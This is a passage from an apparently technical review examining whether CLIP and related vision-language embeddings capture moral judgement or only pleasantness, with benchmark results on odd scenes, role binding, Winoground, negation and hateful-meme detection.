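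How well a valence detector could do depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two ratings across photographs. Someone who knew each photograph's exact valence, and nothing else about it, could predict the moral ratings with an R² of $\rho^2$. To estimate the accuracy on bad and good photographs, suppose that the two ratings jointly follow a bell curve and that the bad and good groups are as large as they are in SMID. The table shows the results for several possible correlations:

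| Correlation between valence and morality | R² from valence alone | Accuracy from valence alone, bad against good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 86% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 97% |

Q16's best accuracy was 96.3%, and Zhu and colleagues' regression on CLIP embeddings had an R² of 0.674. If the correlation between moral and valence ratings in SMID is around 0.9, neither result requires moral information beyond valence, but if it is 0.7, both do.

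The accuracy column is approximate. An R² of 0.674 corresponds to a correlation of 0.82, which the same calculation converts to an accuracy of 92 or 93%. Soft prompts on the same encoder reached 94.5%, so the calculation may slightly underestimate accuracy.

Accuracy is also less informative than R² here, because the test leaves out photographs with middling ratings. At a correlation of 0.8, valence leaves more than a third of the variation in moral ratings unexplained, but it can still be used to classify nine out of ten photographs correctly.

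### Clues from Q16

The labels that worked best for Schramowski and colleagues fit the valence explanation well. They were "negative" and "positive", the words at the ends of SMID's valence scale. SMID's moral scale runs from "immoral/blameworthy" to "moral/praiseworthy", but the pairs "immoral" and "moral" and "blameworthy" and "praiseworthy" were both worse at predicting people's ratings on that scale.

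This is suggestive but not strong evidence. Schramowski and colleagues don't report the accuracy for each pair, so the differences could be small. CLIP may also embed "immoral" poorly because the word is rare in captions, or the cut-off for that pair may be too high or too low.

The images that Q16 flagged in ImageNet are more revealing, and include 797 gas masks, 554 ticks and 397 spiders. ImageNet averages about 1,330 pictures per class, so Q16 flagged roughly 60% of the gas masks and 40% of the ticks, compared with 3% of all pictures. It also flagged burning buildings, injured penguins and dead monkeys. Schramowski and colleagues suggest that most people would find such objects and animals morally questionable, but this is implausible for ticks.

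These flags may be correct, because the question Q16 is named after covers anything that might threaten or cause anxiety, and a close-up of a tick can do that. But Q16's soft prompts were tuned only on moral ratings. If they had captured wrongdoing specifically, Q16 should not have flagged ticks.

Gas masks are a less clear case than ticks because they also appear in pictures of war and riots, so Q16 could have flagged them through a link with violence. Someone who accepts moral foundations theory could even defend flagging ticks, since the theory's purity foundation concerns contamination and disease. But that view treats disgust at a parasite as a moral reaction, which largely removes the distinction between moral and unpleasant.

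We also can't tell from the flags whether the fault lies in the embeddings or in the training examples. The training set had no photographs with middling moral ratings, which probably include most photographs that are unpleasant but innocent. Nothing in training penalised the soft prompts for treating all unpleasant things alike, so they might have done so even if CLIP's embeddings allowed a finer distinction.

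### Predicting feelings with models that learned to recognise objects

The valence explanation requires frozen embeddings to contain a good deal of information about how people feel when they look at a picture. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The perceptual primacy of feeling* using 180 image models, none of them trained on emotions. Their main test set was OASIS, a collection of 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes. One group of 822 people had rated the photographs for valence and arousal (how calming or exciting a picture is), and a separate 751 had rated their beauty. A second set of pictures, including artworks, faces and buildings, had ratings for beauty only.

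The researchers took the output of every layer of every model and fitted a ridge regression to people's average ratings. They predicted each picture's rating from a regression fitted to all the other pictures, and they kept each model's best layer. Their score is the squared correlation between predicted and actual ratings, divided by the most that the noise in the ratings would allow:

$$\frac{r(\text{predicted},\text{actual})^2}{r(\text{half of the raters},\text{other half})^2}$$

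The second correlation includes an adjustment for the smaller number of raters in each half. For valence, the typical predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.663 with the actual ones, and the ratings themselves had a reliability of 0.992. The score is then 0.44/0.98, or 0.45. These are the average scores for 72 models that had learned only to recognise objects in ImageNet:

| Rating | Share of explainable variance |
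|---|---|
| Arousal (OASIS) | 0.51 |
| Valence (OASIS) | 0.45 |
| Beauty (OASIS) | 0.57 |
| Beauty (second set) | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.54 |

Conwell and colleagues conclude that models without feelings explain most of the explainable variance in people's emotional responses. This is true on average but not for valence, the rating that matters most here. Only 17% of raters were further from the group's average valence rating than the typical model was, compared with 78% for arousal and 74% for beauty.

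Better models scored considerably higher. The best one trained on images without captions scored 0.729 across the four sets of ratings, and the best of OpenAI's CLIP models scored 0.870. An embedding can therefore predict feelings quite accurately even if the model wasn't trained to do so.

The predictions depend on what the pictures show, not just on colour or brightness. The last layers, which represent objects and scenes, predicted the ratings much better than the first layers, which represent edges and textures. Networks with random weights did worse than trained ones in every comparison. Among 24 networks with the same architecture and training pictures but different tasks, those trained to recognise objects or scenes predicted the ratings best.

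Training a network to name objects doesn't encourage it to represent valence (pleasantness) any more than morality. The network represents things like snakes, sunsets and wounds, and a regression can weight these features to match either moral or valence ratings. A useful test is whether a regression on moral ratings relies on any features that a regression on valence would ignore.

There may not be a single direction for pleasantness either. Conwell and colleagues fitted a regression to the beauty ratings of landscapes in one set, and its predictions for landscapes in the other had a correlation of about 0.46 with people's ratings. For a regression fitted to faces and tested on the pictures in OASIS, the average correlation was only 0.055. The features that make a face attractive apparently have little to do with those that make other pictures attractive. A moral probe trained on SMID could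 likewise be detecting particular unpleasant things instead of unpleasantness in general, in which case it might fail on unpleasant things that SMID doesn't include.

In OASIS, the models predicted feelings least well for photographs of people, with an average correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.76 for scenes. People appear in 63% of SMID's photographs, and moral judgement is mostly about human action. Valence information may therefore be weakest in the pictures that matter most for the valence explanation.

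### How much captions add

CLIP's lead over models trained without captions could come from the language or from its much larger training set. To separate the two, Conwell and colleagues compared nine models trained on the same 15 million image-text pairs. They came in three sizes, each trained in three ways:

- SimCLR uses only the images and learns to match altered copies of the same picture.
- The CLIP method matches images with captions.
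- SLIP does both at once.

Training on captions instead of images alone raised the score by 0.041 in the small models and 0.046 in the large ones, but lowered it by 0.009 in the medium ones. An earlier study by Conwell and colleagues used the same nine models to predict beauty in OASIS. Averaged over the three sizes, CLIP scored only 0.01 higher than SimCLR, which wasn't statistically significant, while SLIP scored 0.067 higher.

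Even the statistically significant differences should be treated with some caution. The tests allowed for variation between raters, but there was only one trained model of each size and type, and retraining a model from different random weights could plausibly change its score by a few hundredths.

The training data seem to matter at least as much as the captions. OpenAI's large CLIP model, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, scored 0.121 higher than the large SLIP model. The 2025 paper also reports that the large SLIP model scored 0.121 higher than the large model trained only on captions, with the same confidence interval, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

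The beauty study also tested whether a language model could improve on predictions from CLIP's image embeddings. The researchers converted each embedding into a form that GPT-2 could process as if it were the beginning of a text, then fitted regressions to GPT-2's internal layers. These predicted at most 85.3% of the explainable variance, compared with 84.8% for CLIP's image encoder alone, so almost all the useful information was already in the image embedding. When GPT-2 received only its own caption for the picture, the share of variance predicted fell by more than half. Counts of the caption's words predicted only 19%.

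When the training data stay the same, captions appear to add between zero and seven percentage points. Most of the signal comes from learning to tell pictures apart, which is consistent with the fairly good results of ImageNet networks on SMID.

Conwell and colleagues point out that web captions may also express feelings directly, as in "a picture of a beautiful sunset". If people often praise pictures this way in captions on photo-sharing sites, CLIP's training data contains much more direct evidence about which pictures people like than about which acts they condemn.

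### Valence where nobody can do wrong

Yonekura, Kohda and colleagues (2026) show in *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision–Language Representations of Built Environments* that CLIP's embeddings encode valence even for pictures with little or no moral content. They collected 1,544 photographs of offices, living rooms, shrines, factories and other built spaces, leaving out any that showed people or text. About 120 Japanese adults rated each photograph for valence, and about 120 others rated it for arousal.

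They fitted a linear regression to frozen embeddings from CLIP and two other models, using 80% of the photographs for training and the rest for testing. These are the averages over 100 random splits:

| Frozen model | R² for valence | R² for arousal |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.707 | 0.679 |
| Vision transformer trained on image classes | 0.776 | 0.745 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.865 | 0.807 |

The R² of 0.865 for rooms is higher than the 0.674 for morality on SMID, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Yonekura and colleagues used a better version of CLIP, and rooms are more alike than the scenes in SMID, so the regression has to cover fewer kinds of content.

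The results allow a rough check on the valence explanation. An R² of 0.865 means that the predicted and actual ratings correlated at 0.93. Suppose that a probe's predictions correlate with valence in SMID at 0.9, that valence and morality also correlate at 0.9, and that the probe's errors are uncorrelated with morality. Its predictions would then correlate with the moral ratings at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, giving an R² of 0.66, almost exactly what Zhu and colleagues found.

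Valence also affects which photographs have similar CLIP embeddings. Yonekura and colleagues estimated each photograph's valence by averaging the ratings of its five nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space. The estimates correlated at 0.914 with the photographs' own ratings. Neighbouring photographs in OASIS also had similar valence, though to a lesser extent, so the result isn't limited to buildings.

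By contrast, Condez and colleagues found that photographs sharing a moral label were only slightly more similar in CLIP's embedding space than other photographs were. The gap between this result and the one for valence may come from the different tests. The five nearest neighbours of a photograph of a gloomy factory are probably other gloomy factories, whereas a score based on all the photographs with the same label also counts very distant ones. Running the nearest-neighbour test twice on SMID, once with the valence ratings and once with the moral ratings, would give a fair comparison.

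Generative vision-language models predict valence similarly well without any regression. *Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 such models on three sets of 480 to 692 pictures that psychologists use to evoke emotions. Seven of the models also rated the pictures on the same scales as people. Averaged over 50 answers per picture, their ratings correlated with people's at more than 0.84 for valence, but only 0.44 to 0.52 for arousal.

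All 16 models had to predict which emotion people felt most strongly. Anger matters most here because people usually feel it towards someone who has done wrong, while fear and sadness don't need a culprit. On the two sets of photographs, the average F1 score for anger was only 0.12, compared with 0.78 and 0.85 for happiness. Distinguishing anger from other unpleasant feelings therefore seems much harder than distinguishing pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones. But the anger score is very uncertain, because anger was the strongest emotion for only 29 of the 1,196 photographs, which are standard pictures used by psychologists.

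### Why the two may belong together

One reply to the valence explanation is that people don't fully separate morality from pleasantness either. Crone and colleagues note that fast emotional reactions are central to many current theories of moral judgement. If people call a beating wrong partly because it makes them feel bad, valence is one cause of the moral rating. A model that predicts valence then captures part of how people make moral judgements, and it would be misleading to call valence a mere confounder.

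This supports using valence as evidence, but valence and morality are still different. Most people can feel sick while watching an operation and still believe the surgeon is doing good. A model that measured only valence would match people's moral judgements of beatings but not of surgery.

The five moral foundations offer a more promising reply. Zhu and colleagues predicted how relevant each foundation was to a photograph almost as well as they predicted its moral rating, and both pleasant and unpleasant scenes can be highly relevant. Crone and colleagues found that photographs with very high or very low moral ratings were seldom irrelevant to the foundations. Their plot of relevance against morality was therefore V-shaped, and a straight line based on valence fits that shape badly.

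Arousal weakens this argument. In SMID, more exciting photographs were rated as more relevant to all five foundations, and calm ones had relatively little moral content. Valence also helps a little in predicting relevance, because unpleasant photographs tended to be relevant to care or purity more often than pleasant ones. A probe that detected only how intense and how unpleasant a scene was might therefore predict much of the relevance ratings. The success with separate foundations counts against valence as the only signal, but not against emotion more generally.

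A stricter test would be to identify which foundation a photograph concerns most. Crone and colleagues calculate a photograph's uniqueness score for a foundation by subtracting its highest rating on the other four foundations from its rating on that one. If a photograph is rated 5 for care and its next highest rating is 3 for purity, its uniqueness score for care is 2. For each foundation, SMID has at least 46 good and 21 bad photographs with a positive uniqueness score. Among the bad ones, a valence detector should be poor at distinguishing photographs mainly about cheating from those mainly about betrayal.

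Lauer and colleagues came close to this test when they used MoralNet to sort photographs into a good and a bad category for each foundation. A classifier that always told good from bad but guessed the foundation at random would be right 20% of the time, and MoralNet was right 27.4% of the time. MoralNet must have had some information about the foundations, but much of its accuracy could still have come from valence. A probe on CLIP's embeddings might do better.

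### Painful surgery and a cheerful swindle

Separating the two explanations requires scenes in which they make different predictions:

| | Wrong | Not wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant | A guard beating a prisoner | A surgeon setting a broken leg while the patient screams |
| Pleasant | A smiling salesman selling worthless shares to a delighted pensioner | A birthday party |

Suppose a classifier adds $a$ to a picture's score if the scene is unpleasant and $b$ if it is wrong. The beating is both, so it scores $a+b$. The surgery is only unpleasant and scores $a$, the swindle is only wrong and scores $b$, and the party is neither and scores 0. Any classifier with a positive $a+b$ ranks the beating as worse than the party, so a test set of beatings and parties can't be used to tell whether the classifier responds to unpleasantness or wrongdoing. Comparing the surgery with the swindle can distinguish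 the two, because a detector of unpleasantness ranks the surgery as worse and a detector of wrongdoing ranks the swindle as worse.

The swindle is difficult to use as a test because a photograph of it looks just like one of an honest sale. A classifier could miss it even without relying on valence, since the wrong isn't visible. If the photographer makes the wrong visible, for example by showing the salesman winking at an accomplice, viewers will probably find the picture less pleasant. Pleasant photographs of visible wrongdoing may therefore be rare.

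Unpleasant but innocent scenes, such as illness, mourning, accidents and natural disasters, are much easier to find. The most practical test therefore compares two unpleasant scenes, like the surgery and the beating. Their scores differ by $b$, so a pure valence detector can do no better than chance if people find the two equally unpleasant.

The ratings in SMID also allow a statistical version of the test. Let $p$ be a probe's predictions, $m$ the moral ratings and $v$ the valence ratings. The partial correlation measures how well the predictions follow the moral ratings once valence has been subtracted from both:

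$$r_{pm\cdot v}=\frac{r_{pm}-r_{pv}\,r_{mv}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{pv}^2)(1-r_{mv}^2)}}$$

Zhu and colleagues' R² of 0.674 implies that $r_{pm}$ is about 0.82. The other two correlations decide what that means:

| Morality and valence ($r_{mv}$) | Predictions and valence ($r_{pv}$) | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.00 |

The same R² is thus compatible with a strong moral signal beyond valence and with none at all.

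A small positive result would still be ambiguous because valence ratings contain some noise, so controlling for them leaves part of the true valence behind. Suppose a probe detects only valence, its output correlates with true valence at 0.9, and the moral ratings correlate with true valence at 0.92. If the valence ratings have a reliability of 0.95, the partial correlation between the probe's output and the moral ratings is still about 0.19. The 0.24 in the table would then be weak evidence for a moral signal.

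People may find a scene unpleasant because someone in it is doing wrong. Controlling for valence then also removes part of the moral signal, so a partial correlation near zero wouldn't prove that the embeddings lack moral information.

Matching photographs on valence would make the result easier to interpret, although it has the same two problems. A researcher could pair photographs with nearly equal valence ratings but very different moral ratings, then count how often the probe scores the more immoral one as worse. Crone and colleagues provide a script for selecting sets of photographs that match on some ratings and differ on others. The pairs should also match on arousal, since a photograph of a beating probably causes more arousal than one of a funeral.

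The training set matters as much as the test. A probe trained only on clearly bad and clearly good photographs can fit its data without learning to distinguish a beating from an operation. Adding unpleasant but innocent photographs, labelled as not wrong, would train it on that distinction. If it still couldn't separate matched pairs, that would be much better evidence of a limit in the embeddings than Q16's results on ticks and gas masks.

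## Everyday plausibility, and who does what to whom

Some everyday commonsense judgements are much harder than others. CLIP's text embeddings contain a good deal of information about the usual colours of things, but its image embeddings are much less useful for separating odd scenes from normal ones. Moral verdicts often depend on who is doing what to whom, and comparing the image embeddings with captions reveals little about this.

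### Typical colours, shapes and materials

People leave many obvious facts out of ordinary text, a tendency called reporting bias, so matching texts with pictures could teach a text encoder things that text alone doesn't. In *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) collected about 5,000 typical colours, shapes and materials of objects from annotated photographs. They put each object's name into a sentence and fitted a linear classifier to the embeddings from frozen text encoders.

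The classifier got 63.8% of colours right with CLIP's encoder and 51.4% with BERT's. For materials, the scores were 63.0% and 51.1%. For shapes, they were 79.9% and 78.4%, a difference of about two objects.

Some of CLIP's advantage may come from the wording of captions rather than from the pictures. Zhang and colleagues trained another BERT model only on caption text, and its colour predictions matched people's judgements better than the original BERT's. A model trained on both captions and pictures matched them even better. *What do Models Learn From Training on More Than Text?* (2022) reports no significant difference in visual commonsense between image-text models and text models trained on visual descriptions.

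Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Is BERT Blind?*, tested frozen text encoders without fitting a classifier. To find the colour that CLIP associates with bananas, they embedded a sentence with a placeholder, such as "A picture of a … banana", and nine versions that each had a colour in its place. They then chose the colour whose sentence had the highest cosine similarity with the placeholder sentence. The idea is that an unexpected word, such as "blue", changes the embedding more than an expected one. They also needed this method for SBERT, the sentence encoder in which Schramowski and colleagues found a moral direction, but not for BERT, which was built to fill in missing words.

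| Task | Guessing | BERT-base, filling in words | SBERT, similarity | CLIP, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of 52 things | 11% | 35% | 20% | 84% |
| Shape of 109 things | 33% | 56% | 51% | 80% |
| Missing city or country in a question | 0.5% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Missing verb in a sentence | 10% | 90% | 24% | 13% |
| Praise or criticism in a film review | 50% | 62% | 55% | 56% |

Alper and colleagues conclude that image-text training improves text encoders on visual tasks, but that these encoders do worse than text-only ones on other tasks. The table supports the first claim better than the second. On colours, CLIP beats SBERT by 64 points with the same method. On cities and verbs, SBERT also does far worse than BERT, although it wasn't trained on images, so much of CLIP's deficit could come from the similarity method. A trained classifier gets more out of CLIP's text embeddings,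 scoring 74–79% on the ordinary ETHICS test.

### Odd scenes

To judge that a scene is odd, a model has to compare what the picture shows with what usually happens. CLIP's training doesn't require this comparison. Suppose one picture in 1,000 shows a deckchair on a beach and one in 10 million shows a snowman on a beach. Half the pictures of each scene have a caption that names it, and no other pictures have that caption. The ideal score under CLIP's loss is then log 1,000, or 6.9, for the deckchair and its caption, and log 10,000,000, or 16.1, for the snowman and its caption. The odd picture scores higher than the normal one, so a high score doesn't show that a scene is normal.

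A researcher can still compare a picture with written labels such as "strange" and "normal". This works only to the extent that people use such words when they caption odd pictures.

The standard test is WHOOPS!, which Bitton-Guetta, Bitton and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Breaking Common Sense*. Thirty designers used image generators to make 500 pictures that defy common sense. They started with two things that go together, such as Albert Einstein and a notebook, then replaced one, for example swapping the notebook for a smartphone. About 100 of the pictures also have a normal version. When three people judged each picture in these pairs, the majority was right 92% of the time.

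In *Through the Looking Glass*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of model on these pairs. They also built a larger set, WEIRD, for which GPT-4o wrote the captions and another model drew the pictures. Half of the pictures in each set are odd.

| Method | WHOOPS! (204 pictures) | WEIRD (824 pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| SigLIP, zero-shot | 50.5% | 48.9% |
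| CLIP trained on LAION data, zero-shot | 53.9% | 57.3% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, zero-shot | 60.8% | 56.2% |
| SigLIP, fine-tuned | 73.0% | 81.6% |
| Linear probe on LLaVA, a generative vision-language model | 73.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 79.9% | 81.6% |
| People | 92% | 82.2% |

OpenAI's CLIP does only slightly better than guessing, and even this small advantage could come from artistic style. Rykov and colleagues had LLaVA describe every picture and counted how often it used words such as "digital", "generated" or "artistic". In WHOOPS!, such words appeared in the descriptions of 68 of the 102 odd pictures and 37 of the 102 normal ones. Labelling a picture odd whenever these words appeared would be right 65% of the time on WHOOPS!, more often than CLIP, and about 58% of the time on WEIRD. The words may partly reflect the oddness itself, since a viewer might call a picture digital art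 because the scene couldn't be real.

SigLIP scores at chance on WEIRD before fine-tuning and 81.6% after. Because fine-tuning changed the encoder, this doesn't show that the frozen embeddings already separated odd images from normal ones. A linear probe on the frozen embeddings would show whether they did, but Rykov and colleagues fitted probes only to LLaVA.

Their own method reached 87.6% on WEIRD, better than people. It asks LLaVA for several short statements about a picture and trains a classifier to spot contradictions among them. A score above the human one probably means the classifier learned something about how this dataset was put together, since people and the dataset's makers disagree about some labels. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues, 2025) reports a human score of 85% on a Russian benchmark that includes 814 of these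 pictures. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was therefore still 12 points behind people on WHOOPS! but close to them on WEIRD.

### Missing the odd detail

Generative models often fail on these pictures because they miss the odd detail, not because they lack the relevant knowledge. Bitton-Guetta and colleagues had an older model, BLIP2, caption 300 pictures. People judged 89% of its captions for normal pictures correct, but only 49% of those for odd ones. For example, it described a skater on a wooden floor as being on an ice rink. GPT-3 judged oddness correctly 59% of the time when given BLIP2's captions, and 74% of the time when given captions written by people.

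Real photographs show the same pattern. *CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) contains 309 photographs and screenshots with something out of place and 52 normal ones. GPT-4o's descriptions of the anomalies had an F1 score of 51, or 57 when the researchers guided it through several steps. When told what the anomaly was, it correctly explained in 88% of cases why this was unusual. Half of the anomalies covered less than about a sixth of the picture, so they were easy to overlook.

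*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, correctly answered 30.9% of questions about counterintuitive pictures. The correlation between its answers and the correct ones was only 0.05, where guessing would give 0. *Seeing is Believing* (2026), which also tests the newer GPT-5.5, gives each question four possible answers. One describes what the picture shows and the other three describe what one would expect, so a model that relies on expectation instead of the picture will choose a wrong answer.

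### Who hits whom

Suppose an embedding has three numbers, which indicate whether a picture contains a man, a dog and an act of hitting. A photograph of a man hitting a dog and a photograph of a dog playfully hitting a man with its paw would both have the embedding (1, 1, 1). A classifier given only this embedding could not distinguish the cruelty from the game.

Researchers call a model that works like this a bag-of-words model, because it treats a picture or sentence as an unordered collection of parts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argued in 2023 that CLIP often behaves this way.

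An embedding can also record the roles. Imagine that the image encoder uses a fourth number for this, with 1 if the man is hitting and −1 if the dog is. The text encoder stores the same information in a fifth number:

| | Man | Dog | Hitting | Role, in pictures | Role, in texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the man hitting the dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Photograph of the dog hitting the man | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
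| "A man hitting a dog" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "A dog hitting a man" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Each embedding has length 2, and each photograph has a cosine similarity of 3/4 with both captions, so choosing a caption by similarity is no better than chance. Yet a linear probe on the photographs can recover the roles perfectly from the fourth number, and a probe on the captions can recover them from the fifth. If the captions' fifth number were moved into the fourth place, each photograph would have a similarity of 1 with the right caption and 0.5 with the wrong one.

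The attribute probes in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* show that real CLIP embeddings resemble this example, at least for object attributes. The researchers used computer-rendered scenes of two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere, and also had CLIP choose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped.

| Test on scenes with two objects | Guessing | Accuracy |
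|---|---|---|
| Choosing the caption by cosine similarity | 50% | 50–58% |
| Probe on image embeddings | 12–25% | 95–99% |
| Probe on text embeddings | 12–25% | 99–100% |
| Choosing the caption after a linear map of the text embeddings | 50% | 94–97% |

The researchers froze both encoders and trained the linear map on correct and swapped captions. The accuracy of the image probes fell from about 90% to about 60% as the number of objects in the scene grew.

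This is strong evidence about which object is red, but not about who is attacking whom. The closest evidence on roles comes from ARO, a benchmark by Yuksekgonul and colleagues. In one part, a model must choose between a caption that describes a relation and a version with the two participants swapped. In the same paper's rerun of this test, CLIP scored 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The linear map raised this to 82%, which suggests that the frozen embeddings contain some information about roles too.

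However, part of the gain could come from the map learning to prefer sensible sentences. "The cup is holding the woman" makes no sense whatever the picture shows, and because image embeddings have a large part in common, a linear map can give some captions a higher score with every picture. SugarCrepe, another benchmark, uses wrong captions that also make sense. On its swapped captions, the map raised CLIP's score from 62% to 74%. This smaller gain is better evidence that the map uses the picture.

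The evidence on roles is more direct for encoders trained only on text. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes linear probes that identify the subject, verb and object of a sentence from its embedding. Subjects and objects had 77 possible values. The probes were almost perfect for two recent embedding models. For a third, they were almost perfect on the subject and verb but not on the object.

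An embedding that adds up its parts could still preserve roles if the parts were "man as attacker" and "dog as victim" instead of "man", "dog" and "hitting". *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) uses a related test of how well the sum of two object embeddings reproduces CLIP's embedding of a scene with both objects.

Difficulty telling who does what to whom should affect some ways of getting a moral judgement from CLIP more than others. In the example with five numbers, a text-trained classifier learns who hits whom from the fifth number, which is 0 for every photograph, so what it learned about roles is useless for pictures. Written labels have the same problem. A linear probe or soft prompt trained on photographs could use the fourth number, but only if fitting the training labels required it. If nearly every training photograph with a man, a dog and hitting shows the man hitting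 the dog, the first three numbers are enough. A good test would use pairs of photographs with the same participants and the same act, with the roles reversed.

### Winoground

*Winoground* (2022) tests word order with ordinary pictures. Each of its 400 examples has two pictures and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey, illustrates the idea with a dog chasing a cat and a cat chasing a dog.

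The benchmark has three scores. The text score counts an example as correct if each picture is more similar to its own caption than to the other caption. The image score requires each caption to be more similar to its own picture than to the other picture. The group score requires both, so the two matching pairs must each have a higher similarity than either mismatched pair, which happens by chance one time in six.

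| Model | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIP | 31.3% | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| SigLIP 2, giant version | 38.8% | 17.0% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | 69.8% |
| People | – | – | 85.5% |

The scores for guessing and the embedding models come from *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025). The other two come from *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025).

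A model can do worse than guessing if both captions often match the same picture best. Suppose the first picture has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.29 with the other, and the second picture has 0.27 with its own caption and 0.26 with the other. Each picture is closer to the right caption, so the text score counts this example as correct. But both captions are closer to the first picture, perhaps because it shows the dog and the cat more clearly, so the image and group scores count it as wrong. Because the two captions have almost the same embedding, this will happen more often than it would with random similarities.

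Zhu, Zhang and Tang therefore propose a more lenient score. It assigns one caption to each picture and counts the example as correct if the right assignment has the higher total similarity. In the example, 0.30 + 0.27 is more than 0.29 + 0.26, so the assignment is correct. With $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the pictures and $t_1$ and $t_2$ for their captions, the condition is

$$v_1\cdot t_1+v_2\cdot t_2>v_1\cdot t_2+v_2\cdot t_1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (v_1-v_2)\cdot(t_1-t_2)>0$$

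What the two pictures share cancels out, as does what the captions share, so the score measures only whether the difference between the pictures agrees with the difference between the captions. On this score, where guessing gives 50%, a small SigLIP model rose from 10.3% to 67%, and GPT-4.1 from 69.8% to 91.4%.

The 67% shows that the embeddings contain some information about word order that the group score doesn't capture. It is less encouraging for moral judgement, because someone checking a single photograph has no second one with the roles reversed to compare it with. GPT-4.1's 91.4% doesn't show that it outperforms people, because their 85.5% was measured with the stricter score.

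Some failures on Winoground aren't about roles. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis which found that 19.5% of the examples need complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual or almost ungrammatical wording. But this can't explain the difference between SigLIP 2 and GPT-4.1, because both were tested on the same examples. The embedding models have improved only slightly since CLIP, while an ordinary generative model from 2025 came within 16 points of the human group score.

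### Negation

"A man with a knife" and "a man without a knife" differ by only one word, and captions rarely mention what is missing from an image, so CLIP gets little training in telling the two apart.

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark with two kinds of task. In the first, a model searches for pictures that contain some things but not others, and is scored on its top five results. In the second, the model chooses between descriptions that differ only in what they affirm or deny. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) summarises the results as close to chance, with a strong bias towards affirmation. It says the problem remains unsolved even after several groups added captions with negation to the training data, and attributes this to the way these models compare images with texts.

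Negation can make labels unreliable. Suppose a moderator compares pictures with "a photograph that shows violence" and "a photograph that shows no violence". If the "no" barely changes CLIP's embedding of the sentence, minor differences in wording decide the result. "A photograph of a peaceful scene" is probably a better second label, because it describes something a picture can show.

A text-trained classifier has a similar weakness with negation. "I told the police what I saw" and "I didn't tell the police what I saw" can deserve opposite verdicts, as can many of the paired scenarios in ETHICS. This weakness may be one reason classifiers on CLIP's text embeddings did no better than guessing on the Hard Test.

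Generative models have also done poorly on negation. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) used language models to negate questions from existing tests, which gave 7,379 questions with two possible answers each. Twenty generative models did much worse on the negated questions than on the originals. Within a family of models, performance first fell with size and then rose again for the largest models, so size seems to help eventually. These models are now more than a year old.

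### When picture and words depend on each other

In a meme, the picture and the words can each be harmless while the combination is hateful. Facebook built the Hateful Memes dataset to test this. *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models* (2022) describes the dataset as 10,000 memes labelled "hateful" or "not hateful".

Here are four invented memes, made from two pictures and two texts:

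| | Picture of rubbish bags | Picture of refugees |
|---|---|---|
| "Time to take out the rubbish" | Harmless | Hateful |
| "Meet the refugees next door" | Hateful | Harmless |

Suppose that a linear classifier receives the embedding of the picture and the embedding of the text side by side. Its score is then a number $a$ for the picture plus a number $b$ for the text. To classify all four memes correctly, both hateful ones must score above the cut-off and both harmless ones below it. But the two hateful memes have the same total score as the two harmless ones:

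$$(a_{\text{refugees}}+b_{\text{rubbish}})+(a_{\text{bags}}+b_{\text{neighbours}})=(a_{\text{bags}}+b_{\text{rubbish}})+(a_{\text{refugees}}+b_{\text{neighbours}})$$

So no choice of weights works, however good the two embeddings are. The classifier needs a feature that depends on the picture and the text together. The cosine similarity between the two embeddings would be enough here, because the text fits the picture in both harmless memes and clashes with it in both hateful ones. It wouldn't be enough in general, since plenty of harmless jokes also depend on a clash.

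The usual measure on Hateful Memes is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random hateful meme scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning*, found that the embeddings in systems based on CLIP were not sensitive enough to the small differences that make a meme hateful. They trained a new embedding space to separate hateful memes from harmless ones and reached an AUC of 87%. Because they trained on labelled memes, this result doesn't show what CLIP's original embeddings could do.

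Language models don't automatically solve the problem either. In *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025), zero-shot Llama had an AUC of 50.05%, an accuracy of 39.6% and an F1 score, averaged over the two classes, of 28.7%. Llama probably gave almost every meme the same label, because a classifier that always gave the same label and had the same accuracy would have an F1 score of 28.4%. In the same comparison, models that used both the picture and the text consistently did better than models that used only one.

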